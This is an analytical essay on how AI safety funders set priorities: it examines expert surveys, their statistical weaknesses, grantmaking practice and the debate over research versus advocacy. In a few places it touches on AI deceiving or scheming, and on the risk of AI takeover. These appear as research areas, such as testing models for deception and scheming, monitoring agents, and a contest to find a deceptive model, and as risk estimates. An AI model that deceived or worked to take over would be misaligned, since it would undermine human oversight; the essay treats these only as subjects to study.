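An expert ranking directly shows only what the respondents thought about the question, as worded, when they answered it. Whether it is also evidence of what the interventions would do depends on how the respondents formed their opinions. A cardiologist's opinion of an untested drug deserves some weight because the cardiologist has seen earlier drugs succeed and fail. AI safety experts have had similar feedback about whether a training method changes a model's behaviour, but none about whether it prevents a catastrophe. Their opinions are therefore probably most reliable about the early steps in a theory of change, where funders already have the best measurements.

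The question experts are asked also has to match the decision it will inform. An expert may rightly believe that audits matter more than videos but not know which would benefit more from the next million dollars.

### Surveys before 2025

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, a grantmaker writes that it's difficult to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* describes a late-2022 questionnaire, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, that went to 229 people in the field and drew 107 replies. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals and described their "theory of victory", their main plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of advanced AI safely.

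The 53 goals were broader than particular interventions. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with a goal from global health, developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. A funder could pursue that goal through a good laboratory or a bad one, so readers can infer little about any single grant from a high rating for its goal.

The survey's influence is hard to trace, partly because readers at first had to request access to the results and agree to a policy on sharing them. The survey also became dated quickly, as OpenAI released ChatGPT within weeks of the last replies. A member of the survey team later warned that readers might notice odd omissions.

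In 2023, *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported the results of a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 responded. They rated 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39, a majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement.

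This was useful to anyone who wanted to show that the practices weren't fringe ideas. It was much less useful for choosing between them, because respondents could agree with one practice without having to rate any other lower. A developer that could adopt only five of the 50 would have to rely on small differences near the top of the scale.

The wording of each intervention also matters a good deal. Outside audits of models ranked third, with an average of 1.8, while outside audits of a company's governance ranked 31st. Audits under the Illinois law check compliance and internal controls, so they are in some ways closer to governance audits, though a campaigner for an audit law might prefer to quote the ranking for model audits.

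For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and to say what the community had done. He also asked which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire.

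Interpretability research was the most popular answer, with six people in favour and two against. Four favoured testing models from the outside, and four wanted research that helps governments. With only 17 people interviewed, the order of these answers means almost nothing, and McLean warns that people who didn't mention an idea weren't necessarily against it. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, a historically influential safety organisation, but nobody from MIRI was available to take part.

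Interviews can reveal why experts disagree. One interviewee thought that outside testing might provide 85% of what developers need, while interpretability had more potential but had so far given researchers nothing to build on. Another thought only interpretability could rule out deception. A funder could act on that disagreement, for example by paying for a contest in which teams using each method try to find a deceptive model.

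### Multiplying importance by tractability

The most ambitious ranking came in May 2025. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Only 53 did, giving 546 assessments, or about five per area. For each area, they said how strongly they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5:

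- *Importance.* Solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage.
- *Tractability.* About $10 million of additional money over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

The final score, called promise, is the average importance multiplied by the average tractability, so the maximum is 25. The top six were:

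| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models help with weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
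| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

Weapons tests came second, but only three people rated them, and a one-point change in one person's importance rating could have moved them to first or fifth. The average importance of 4.67 means that two people answered 5 and one answered 4, for a total of 14. The tractability ratings added up to 13, so the score was 14/3 × 13/3, or about 20.2. If one of the people who answered 5 on importance had answered 4, the score would have been 18.8 and weapons tests would have come fifth. If the person who answered 4 had answered 5, the score would have been 21.7 and weapons tests would have come first.

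More raters make the scores more precise without settling the ranking. Sixteen experts rated detecting hidden abilities, the most for any area, and they agreed unusually well. But if we treat them as a random sample and their two ratings as independent, the variances that O'Brien and colleagues report imply a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. The true score could then lie between about 17.0 and 20.2, which covers third place to about sixteenth.

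The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is more likely to reflect a real difference. The lowest of the 76 ranked areas, a branch of deep learning theory, scored 4.67. It also had only three raters, but they gave it an average of 2 for importance, while all three people who rated forecasting gave it a 5. So a funder can reasonably use the ranking to separate promising areas from unpromising ones, but not to choose between second place and sixth.

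O'Brien and colleagues ranked 76 of the 105 areas, sensibly leaving out the 29 that had two or fewer ratings for either question. These included auditing mechanisms, methods for preventing concentration of power, and tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Readers could easily mistake a missing area for an unpromising one. The funder choosing between an audit campaign and a method for detecting hidden abilities would find the detection method in sixth place and nothing about audits.

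The importance and tractability scores measure agreement, so their product doesn't measure risk reduction. Multiplying them would make sense if importance measured how much risk disappears when researchers solve a problem, and tractability measured how much of the solution $10 million buys. The product would then be the risk reduction from a $10 million grant. As it is, an area that could prevent an accident with 200 deaths and one that could prevent human extinction might both deserve a 5 for importance. So might an area that removes 0.5% of the risk and one that removes 5%. Tractability scores have a similar limitation, because researchers can make measurable progress for years without solving the core problem.

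The numbers on the scale are also arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, the top area scores 4.6 times as high as the bottom one. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 4, it would score 9.8 times as high. The top six would stay in the same order, so this is a minor problem for the ranking. But a score of 20 isn't twice as good as a score of 10, so the scores are unsuitable for cost-effectiveness calculations.

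Some areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. Controlling access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), for example, scored 4.75 and 2.75. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that such areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. They may be right, but the survey asked only about $10 million, so a low rating could equally mean that no amount of money would help much.

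### A consensus and a vote from 2026

In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the result in July as the *2026 Singapore Consensus*. They based the first draft on research proposals in the *International AI Safety Report* and similar documents, then revised it over several rounds of comments from the steering committee and the participants.

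This process is good at removing ideas that many experts would reject, but bad at setting priorities, because the easiest way to satisfy a participant who wants another topic is to add it. For biological and chemical security alone, the priorities include studies of how much AI helps attackers, filters for training data, ways to make a model permanently forget dangerous knowledge, and screening of DNA orders. The document doesn't indicate which of these a funder with money for only one should choose.

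Bengio and colleagues are more useful to funders where they say that research isn't the main obstacle. On AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, they call the science comparatively mature and say that the main obstacles to progress are standardisation and adoption. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Funders need to know where more effort would help, and these judgements suggest that some money should go to getting developers to use the methods they already have.

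In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various problems on the current margin. The scale ran from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers made public. The average was +0.78 for the danger that people use AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14.

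Attendees could also choose up to three of 14 kinds of work as those most in need of significantly more resources. Advocacy came first, followed by policy and governance. Technical safety research came tenth, with 15% choosing it. *The bottleneck is political will, not research* cites the survey in its case for more advocacy.

These leaders may think that takeover by misaligned AI already gets most of the attention, so their answers don't show that they consider it a small problem. One commenter also pointed out that respondents could read the question in two ways. Some might have voted for more of everything, while others might have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another. An average of the two kinds of answer is hard to interpret.

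The average of −0.14 also combines two groups of attendees with different views on timing. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. Their disagreement about what to fund was therefore partly about timing, and better forecasts might do more to resolve it than another vote would.

### Specialists rating their own fields

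O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited lead authors from the papers they had chosen as examples of each area, then let them pick the categories that matched their expertise. The respondents therefore knew the subject, but they were also the people who would receive the funding. In the survey, 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, which is weaker evidence because they were rating their own fields.

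The researchers hoped that asking everyone about their own field would spread the bias evenly. If every specialist rated their own field half a point too high, the ranking would hardly change. But the bias may well differ between fields, since only some are short of money, and nobody can check this because the survey was anonymous.

Some evidence suggests that the bias isn't overwhelming. The people who chose deep learning theory rated several of its areas very low in importance, which they wouldn't have done if they only wanted to promote their field. A better survey could ask both specialists and outsiders to rate each area. If biosecurity researchers and interpretability researchers both put weapons tests near the top, a funder could trust the result more than if only biosecurity researchers did.

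The results of surveying a whole community can also depend on who is invited. Everyone at the Summit had some reason to care about existential risk, and one commenter guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Academic machine-learning researchers might have chosen a different top three.

### Agreement among people who read the same things

Experts rated tests for dangerous capabilities highly in surveys in both 2023 and 2025, and O'Brien and colleagues say their result corroborates the earlier one. It does so only if the second group formed its opinion independently, but some respondents may have taken part in both surveys, and many of the others had probably read the first one.

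The overlap is easier to see elsewhere. Stuart Russell, Chris Meserole and Mary Phuong are on Schuett and colleagues' published list of participants and also contributed to the Singapore document. Yoshua Bengio sat on that document's steering committee and chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, one of its main sources. At the Summit, the organisers initially recommended memos to attendees, including some calling for more work on people seizing power with AI. An organiser said that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any.

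None of this is improper, since experts are supposed to read each other's work. But it means that 59 answers contain less information than 59 independent ones. If any two respondents' errors have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of respondents = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 59 respondents and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent answers is about two. Adding a thousand more respondents would barely help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. If the correlation is 0.1, the 59 answers are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Nobody knows the real correlation, but a funder should give more weight to agreement among people who usually disagree than to agreement among a large number of colleagues.

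### What the money would add

Funders also learn little about counterfactuals and costs from expert ratings. The statement on tractability is more informative on these points than most, because it specifies an amount of additional funding and a period. But the amount is the same for all 105 areas, so a funder can't tell whether $1 million would achieve most of the benefit in one area while another needs $100 million.

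The ratings also don't account for what other people will do. As a hypothetical example, suppose two areas each score 20. In the first, AI companies are about to spend $100 million, and the funder's $10 million would bring the solution forward by a month. In the second, nobody else is interested, and the same $10 million would bring it forward by three years. An expert could honestly give both areas the same ratings, since $10 million buys measurable progress in each.

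This worry is plausible for the areas ranked near the top. O'Brien and colleagues note that leading AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits already test for dangerous capabilities, and that Open Philanthropy had given $25 million in grants for measuring what AI agents can do. They still think the work needs more money, and five of the 31 respondents who prioritised such approaches said that a lack of funding for talented people was the main obstacle. But five specialists asking for more money in their own field is weak evidence of how much another grant would add.

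### Surveying goals or reasoning back to them

One critic, in a forum discussion of AI governance, thinks that working out which intermediate goals are worth pursuing can be very valuable, but that a survey is the wrong way to do it. In the critic's view, researchers should start from the end goal, such as not dying because of AI, and reason backwards to what would have to happen first. They should also attack each other's ideas, identify the main barriers, and collect information about the available options. The aim is to discover goals and obstacles that nobody had thought of. The critic accepts that surveys can show people what everyone else believes, but considers that a separate purpose.

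The criticism is right about ratings, because an average of opinions can't contain an idea that wasn't on the list. It's less fair to surveys as a whole, which can also collect new ideas. Respondents to the 2023 survey suggested 50 more practices, respondents in 2025 suggested 16 more research directions, and Rethink Priorities asked for goals it had missed. Reasoning backwards has its own weakness, because one person's chain of steps includes that person's mistakes. For example, the four-step chain for the Illinois audits left out deterrence.

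Surveys can also help people decide where to do the careful thinking. Rethink Priorities hoped that its results would help target further work on how much to focus on each goal, and ratings can do this by exposing disagreement. In the 2025 survey, raters disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety people can verify. The average tractability rating was mildly positive, at 3.33, but the variance among the 12 raters was 2.97. The highest possible variance, with half answering 1 and half answering 5, is about 4.4. Some raters evidently thought that $10 million would achieve a lot, while others thought it would achieve almost nothing.

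This area came 45th, so a funder who went by the score would skip it. But if the optimists are right, it belongs near the top, so finding out whether they are could be much more valuable than another study of an area that everyone already likes. The first step should be to interview some of the raters, because they may have had different things in mind. McLean found that his interviewees often answered subtly different questions, even with him in the room to explain.

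Experts could also estimate the steps in a chain instead of judging the whole intervention. For example, they could estimate how often an auditor working under the Illinois rules would notice a serious violation, and practice audits would later show whose estimates were right. The existing tractability ratings are partly testable too. By March 2027, two years will have passed since the last replies, and someone could check which of the areas that received roughly $10 million made measurable progress. If the highly rated areas did no better than the others, funders would have reason to give the next ranking less weight.

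## Who does prioritisation research, and how funders use it

Expert surveys are public, and research groups publish work on which problems matter. Funders decide where AI safety money goes by comparing specific projects, and they don't publish most of their comparisons or reasoning.

### Research groups, funders and career advisers

80,000 Hours lists organisations where people can do macrostrategy research. Several of them also give money away or advise donors:

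| Organisation | Relevant work, according to 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|
| Forethought | The full range of challenges from explosive AI progress, and what a good future after it would look like |
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts and detailed scenarios of how advanced AI could arrive |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Macrostrategy under an agenda called "strategic readiness" |
| Rethink Priorities | Cross-cause questions, mostly not about AI, and a new AI strategy team that had published nothing when the list appeared |
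| Macroscopic Ventures | Research and grants on concentration of power and worst-case futures |
| Longview Philanthropy | Research to guide grants for "better futures" |
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | A special projects team that plans for advanced AI arriving soon |

A few years ago, a list of organisations doing this research would probably have started with the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, both at the University of Oxford and both now closed. Academics can still work on these questions, but 80,000 Hours thinks they usually get less useful feedback and have fewer ways to influence decisions than people at a dedicated organisation. Dedicated organisations rely mostly on donations, so some of the people who study how donors should spend their money also depend on that money.

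80,000 Hours uses this research to rank problems and careers. Career advisers have more use for broad assessments than a funder with a deadline does, because someone who trains for five years can't follow a ranking of grants that changes every year. 80,000 Hours also says that whether it is right to focus so heavily on AI is an open question for macrostrategy researchers.

Longview advises donors who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. It uses cost-effectiveness estimates, according to a staff member's comment on Trazzi's question about a GiveWell for AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on a group of recommenders to judge applications. Coefficient Giving's own grantmakers investigate projects and recommend them to donors.

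### From a finding to a grant

Shulman and Bostrom's early work on AI welfare may have influenced Longview's decision to invite proposals for work on digital sentience. The connection is undocumented, but it would fit 80,000 Hours' account of how macrostrategy spreads, in which grantmakers and nonprofit founders take up ideas before they reach governments and companies.

Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, distinguishes passive from active grantmaking. A passive grantmaker evaluates the applications it receives, while an active one identifies missing work and looks for someone to do it. Longview's invitation was an example of active grantmaking. Research on priorities can do more for an active grantmaker because it can lead to a project that nobody had proposed. A passive grantmaker can only use it to choose among existing applications.

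Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, said in 2021 that the organisation had trouble with active grantmaking because it didn't know what to look for. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible intermediate goals with experienced people in the field, and they agreed on very little, not even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe.

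Open Philanthropy found it hard to find good grants because it didn't know which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. Few people shared its concern for the very long-term future, so most of its AI governance money went to people who didn't. If it had known which goals to pursue, it could have paid many more of these people to work on them, whatever their own reasons for doing so, and it therefore funded research on intermediate goals.

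Muehlhauser also warned that the research was very hard, since several people, including him, had tried it without making things much clearer. One reader was surprised and thought the work was neglected, because nobody seemed to have published even a list of plausible goals. Rethink Priorities' survey for Open Philanthropy, which began the following year, produced such a list.

More recently, current and former staff of the organisation have pointed to other shortages. In a later post, Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to action that would really reduce the risk. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving has argued that many people about to join research organisations would do more good by building the field's capacity. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, by someone who recently left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, argues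 that the field needs more grantmakers. None of these is an official position, and people may notice the shortage closest to their own job. Still, if political will or staff is now the main constraint, another study of intermediate goals is probably worth less to this funder than one was in 2021.

A grant recommendation still needs a funder's approval. Open Philanthropy historically sent most of its recommendations to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, so his team recommended such projects to other donors. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for these projects, but that years of searching had turned up only a few good enough to recommend.

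A critic in the same discussion doubted that the donor's preferences mattered so little. The critic guessed that Good Ventures still provided about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, which Muehlhauser denied. The critic also suspected that staff would estimate cost-effectiveness less accurately where their main donor had strong opinions. Outsiders can't check that suspicion without seeing the estimates. A study could correctly identify the best project and still change nothing if no suitable applicant exists or the donor doesn't want to fund it.

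### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

GiveWell publishes estimates of what its recommended charities achieve per dollar, and the reasoning behind them. Trazzi wanted similar estimates for AI safety, such as that giving $10 million to a particular organisation would cut the risk of extinction by 0.01% to 0.1%. Michael Dickens replied that nobody could make such an estimate with anything like GiveWell's rigour. Somebody could make a very rough one, but they would have to invent some inputs that readers would disagree about, and changing those inputs would radically change the answer. He still thought people should try more often.

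Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, added several barriers:

- AI changes quickly, so an estimate soon goes out of date. A line of technical research can go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party can lose most of its value after an election. By contrast, one trial that she gave as an example of GiveWell's evidence took about eight years.
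- Fewer small and medium-sized donors would respond to the estimates, which makes them less valuable.
- Comparing AI safety with GiveWell's charities raises hard philosophical questions, for instance about population ethics and how many beings will exist in the far future.

The last barrier matters much less to a funder choosing between two ways to reduce the same AI risk. The speed of change is a better objection, but it also applies to risk estimates, and it may be a reason to produce quick, cheap evaluations rather than none.

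Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested estimating what an extra million dollars would do under stated assumptions, and repeating this for several worldviews. This seems sensible, because the alignment fan and the cultural plateau fan disagreed about whether a safety tool would help at all, and a single average of their views would have been useless to both.

Austin Chen of Manifund gave mostly social reasons for the scarcity of public analysis. AI safety is a small field where people share opinions by word of mouth. Few people are good at this kind of analysis, and they must also be comfortable criticising people they know. Large funders have little reason to publish their analyses, because they will get money either way and publishing exposes them to criticism.

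Publishing a model can, however, expose mistakes that might go uncorrected in a private one. Dickens had made a rough model of AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat questions about animals, and mentioned it in the discussion. Within hours Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the project had cost roughly $30,000, about a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. If the rest of the model was right, the project was about ten times as cost-effective as Dickens had estimated.

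In April 2026 Chen wrote that a newer project, grantmaking.ai, was looking for people who could do such analysis at scale. Kim was helping the training organisation BlueDot develop a course on AI safety grantmaking, which could eventually ease the shortage of evaluators.

The Unjournal organises public reviews of research. Its *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) says that the group had tracked AI as a priority for more than a year without settling on a strategy. It was still considering whether to review the philosopher Toby Ord's six-month-old essay on the limits of one method of training AI models. Newer results had since changed the evidence, but nobody had independently checked his chain of calculations. Even a prompt review of an essay wouldn't be enough for a donor to decide which organisation to fund.

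### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe thinks AI safety funders support far too much research of every kind. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that stopped operating in 2025 after most of the field's large funders turned it down. He therefore has a grievance against those funders, but also experience that few AI safety researchers have.

He counted people who work on AI governance in the United States, using organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He classed anyone with a title such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and anyone with a title such as "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff by what their organisations did, and left out government employees, most professors and everyone in technical safety. He found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers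 for every advocate.

The count is rough, and he didn't publish the list of names, though he offered to show it to people with a good reason. Adding CAIP's own ten people as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1, while adding the 22 staff of Epoch AI as researchers would raise it to 4.0. Many researchers also brief officials, but he estimated that even if they all spent a tenth of their time on this, at half an advocate's effectiveness, the ratio would still be almost three. The ratio is probably about right for the people he set out to count.

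It's less obvious that the ratio is wrong. Green-Lowe compares the field to a building site. A surveyor can be worth hiring if there are a thousand carpenters to benefit from the survey, but with two carpenters it would be better to hire a third. His argument amounts to this:

impact = number of advocates × effectiveness of each advocate

With about 56 advocates, adding one raises the total by 1.8%. Adding a researcher would help more only if it made the existing advocates more than 1.8% more effective. Even on the generous assumption that advocates' effectiveness grows in proportion to the number of researchers, another researcher would raise it by only 0.5%. On these assumptions, he is right that the next person should be an advocate.

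But the formula leaves out research that reaches companies, officials and funders directly rather than through those 56 people. It also assumes that effective advocacy is helpful. If advocates are promoting a law that does more harm than good, hiring more of them makes things worse, and a single study that exposes the mistake could be worth more than a dozen new advocates.

Green-Lowe also ranks work by its distance from government action. Passing a law is level 0, lobbying for it is level 1, drafting it is level 2, commenting on a proposal is level 3, and general theory or prediction is level 4. He puts papers that evaluate a policy's likely impact at level 3 and a RAND report on whether AI could cause extinction at level 4. By his standard, intervention research is only slightly more useful than broad risk assessment, and the field has too much of both.

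### Policies that nobody drafts

The best evidence for his view is a list of 11 "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but, as far as he knew, nobody had fully worked out. In 2020, for example, researchers suggested that AI companies should promise to share enormous profits with the rest of humanity. Their proposal included something like tax brackets, but nobody wrote a clause that a company could add to its charter. Other researchers recommended that AI developers carry insurance, without settling how much.

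Drafting a bill can also reveal problems that a literature review would miss. When CAIP wrote a model bill, people kept asking which department would run the new office it would create. The obvious choice was NIST, the federal standards agency, but CAIP learned that NIST didn't regulate companies and didn't want to start. An evaluator of the bill would have needed to know this, because an office that no agency wants to run is unlikely to enforce much.

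One reader replied that the field should propose far more policies than it drafts, because a few good ones probably account for most of the benefit. The reader thought only three of the 11 were clearly good and worth pursuing soon, and couldn't tell whether three others, including the insurance rule, would help or harm. Green-Lowe answered that he didn't mind having ten times as many ideas as drafts, but objected to spending ten times as much effort on the ideas, because thinking of a policy should be quick compared with writing it.

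Both are partly right. If informed readers can't tell whether a policy would do good, somebody should find out before advocates spend a year promoting it. That is a reason for more intervention research, but hardly for more general discussion of the same 11 ideas. Drafting the policies would also help evaluators, since nobody can estimate the effect of an insurance rule that doesn't specify an amount.

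### Grant decisions without written scores

Green-Lowe also complained that AI governance donors had nothing better than a "vibes-based metric" for deciding which organisations were good at advocacy. He thought they had relied far too much on a co-founder's loss of interest in CAIP. Open Philanthropy gave a different explanation in its rejection letter. Without giving figures, it praised some of CAIP's policy work but doubted CAIP's political skill and concluded that CAIP's counterfactual impact was too small.

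Before CAIP, he spent five years helping American counties award grants for homelessness services. The counties published a scoring guide in advance and scored each application against it. Providing the promised number of apartments, for example, earned up to eight points. He found nothing comparable in AI safety. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations but weighed them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded it if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point, but he could find no written rule for choosing the score.

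One of the fund's managers once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe, so a project that cut the risk by one basis point would earn 100. He later decided that estimating this correctly was too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. Another manager doubted that any working fund had formal criteria, and Green-Lowe replied with several examples from ordinary philanthropy. A third grantmaker worried that applicants would pursue the points instead of the goal, for example by holding hundreds of worthless meetings with congressional staff.

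Written scores would make funding decisions easier to check and would show applicants what a funder wanted. They wouldn't solve the harder problem of working out how many meetings with a senator's aide are worth as much as one good research paper. Such a meeting is a long way from preventing a catastrophe, whereas an apartment for a homeless family is close to the final goal.

As a fallback, he says that grantmakers who can't estimate a project's effect even to within a factor of ten should stop picking individual projects and fund every plausible one in the most effective category, which he takes to be advocacy. But they would need much the same estimates to know which category that is.

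### Whether political will is the bottleneck

In July 2026 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), made a broader case for advocacy in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He argues that people already know enough to act, but that most of the officials who would have to act don't believe there is a serious problem. As an example, he cites screening orders of synthetic DNA, a cheap, familiar precaution that governments still hadn't made compulsory. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He acknowledges a stake in the question, since his organisation holds such conversations.

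Part of Segerie's evidence is a search of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader then used an AI model to search for ideas rather than words and found concerns about losing control of AI in 108 submissions, or 7%. Segerie reread the most relevant ones and found about nine that clearly discussed extinction or permanent disempowerment. This supported his claim that few organisations mention extinction, but the word search had greatly understated interest in loss of control.

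To show what political will could achieve, Segerie cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Greenblatt originally put the risk of AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as now and 7% under a strong, well-enforced international agreement. After Greenblatt revised his view, Segerie changed the second figure to about 19%. With that change, the agreement would reduce the risk by 26 percentage points, or 58%.

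This very large effect would come from the agreement itself, not from a meeting with an official. If a year of advocacy raised the chance of such an agreement by 0.01 percentage points (an invented figure), the expected reduction in risk would be 0.26 basis points. That might still be excellent value, but it depends on the actual increase in probability, for which Segerie has no estimate. He admits that the effects of advocacy are mostly hard to see, and cites a study of political canvassing in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He takes this as a reason to repeat the message, but it also suggests that changing each mind could be expensive.

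Segerie's argument also relies on broad risk assessment. The policy analyst Dean Ball worries that early regulation will lock in bad rules. Segerie replies that if the chance of takeover is about even, doing nothing is far more dangerous than a bad rule, and he attributes most of their disagreement to Ball's much lower estimate of the risk. If he is right, P(doom) does matter here, because it changes whether advocating early rules looks helpful or reckless.

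Segerie wants research to continue, but with at least as many advocates as researchers in the field. On Green-Lowe's figures, that would mean moving about 73 of the 202.5 researchers into advocacy. He also wants more research on what persuades officials, better ways to measure political will, and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in AI models. A professional advocate who commented on the post described a trial with about 3,500 participants that tested how 11 possible harms from AI affected people's willingness to act. People raised job loss first, but it was one of the weakest harms at getting them to act. Reading about AI in warfare increased concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. These findings came from intervention research, and a campaign could use them straight away.

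Muehlhauser agrees that political will is lacking but is less optimistic about public argument. He thinks most concrete progress, such as chip export controls and the EU's code of practice for AI developers, came from dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. They needed specific proposals as well as officials who would listen. So it's quite possible that politics is the main obstacle overall, but that a particular law still lacks a careful study of what it should require.

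### How a broad review became a narrow one

In 2025 Rethink Priorities commissioned Dickens to review all of AI safety and governance and find neglected interventions. He instead reviewed two areas, advocacy about existential risk from AI and making advanced AI go well for animals. He had three months, and says he spent an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral thesis.

His reasons show how researchers settle the scope of such work in practice. He set aside technical safety because it already had more money and other people knew more about it. He set aside policy research because he thought advocacy was more neglected, and since many policies seemed helpful, he didn't try to work out which were best. He mostly left out digital minds and AI-enabled coups because he saw no clear way to solve these problems in time and found it hard to compare their importance.

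He reasoned that if there is an 80% chance that an AI aligned with human values will also be good for animals, there is a 20% chance that it won't be. Work on that problem gets far less than 20% as much money as AI safety does, so he thinks the next dollar may do more good there. That conclusion holds only if the two kinds of work would be about equally effective with the same funding and the outcomes are about equally important. Neither is obvious, and a problem can be neglected because nobody has found anything useful to do about it.

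These choices are reasonable for one person with three months, and Dickens explains them openly, but a funder could easily misread the result. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities wrote, describes a landscape analysis covering 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations. Dickens writes in his introduction that he looked at two areas instead of doing a broad review. He didn't evaluate any technical projects, so his four top projects, which include talking to policymakers and drafting legislation, are only the best he found within the areas he had chosen.

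Dickens and Segerie both support their case for advocacy with Green-Lowe's count. Much of the evidence in all three therefore comes from the same few hours of work on LinkedIn, and a funder who reads them might wrongly think that three people had independently found a shortage of advocates.

### What researchers get rewarded for

Researchers who want readers, citations or an academic job have good reason to study AI risk broadly rather than evaluate particular interventions. An estimate of the chance of extinction can interest any funder, journalist or student who follows AI, while an evaluation of one campaign interests perhaps a dozen people and may be out of date within a year.

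Journals and research groups also value new ideas, and a broad theory usually offers more of them than a careful check of whether a grant worked. The Unjournal lists five works as the most relevant it has reviewed in this area. One is the 2023 survey on what AI developers should do, another reports the 2022 forecasting tournament, and the other three are about economic growth, science and technological risk. None evaluates a particular intervention. The sample is small, but it suggests that even an organisation set up to judge research for its usefulness has found mostly broad work to review.

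Broad work is also less likely to offend anyone. An evaluation of advocacy groups might conclude that some of them waste money, while a survey that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% doesn't criticise any organisation. The evaluator could later need a job, a reference or a grant from the people criticised. Even the analysis of AI safety videos, which was mostly favourable, led to a public argument about one creator's costs. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* lists the difficulty of saying no to people among the job's drawbacks, and a public evaluator would have to do so openly.

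Funders have to choose between particular projects, so they need to study interventions even if the results won't be published. Because some of these evaluations stay private, the published literature probably makes the field look more tilted towards broad assessment than it is. Nobody outside the funders can tell how large this effect is, or how good the private evaluations are.

A funder could reduce this problem without naming rejected applicants by publishing, two years after each grant, its original forecast alongside what happened. Longview says it includes quantitative predictions when it recommends a grant to donors, so it has already done most of the work for those grants.
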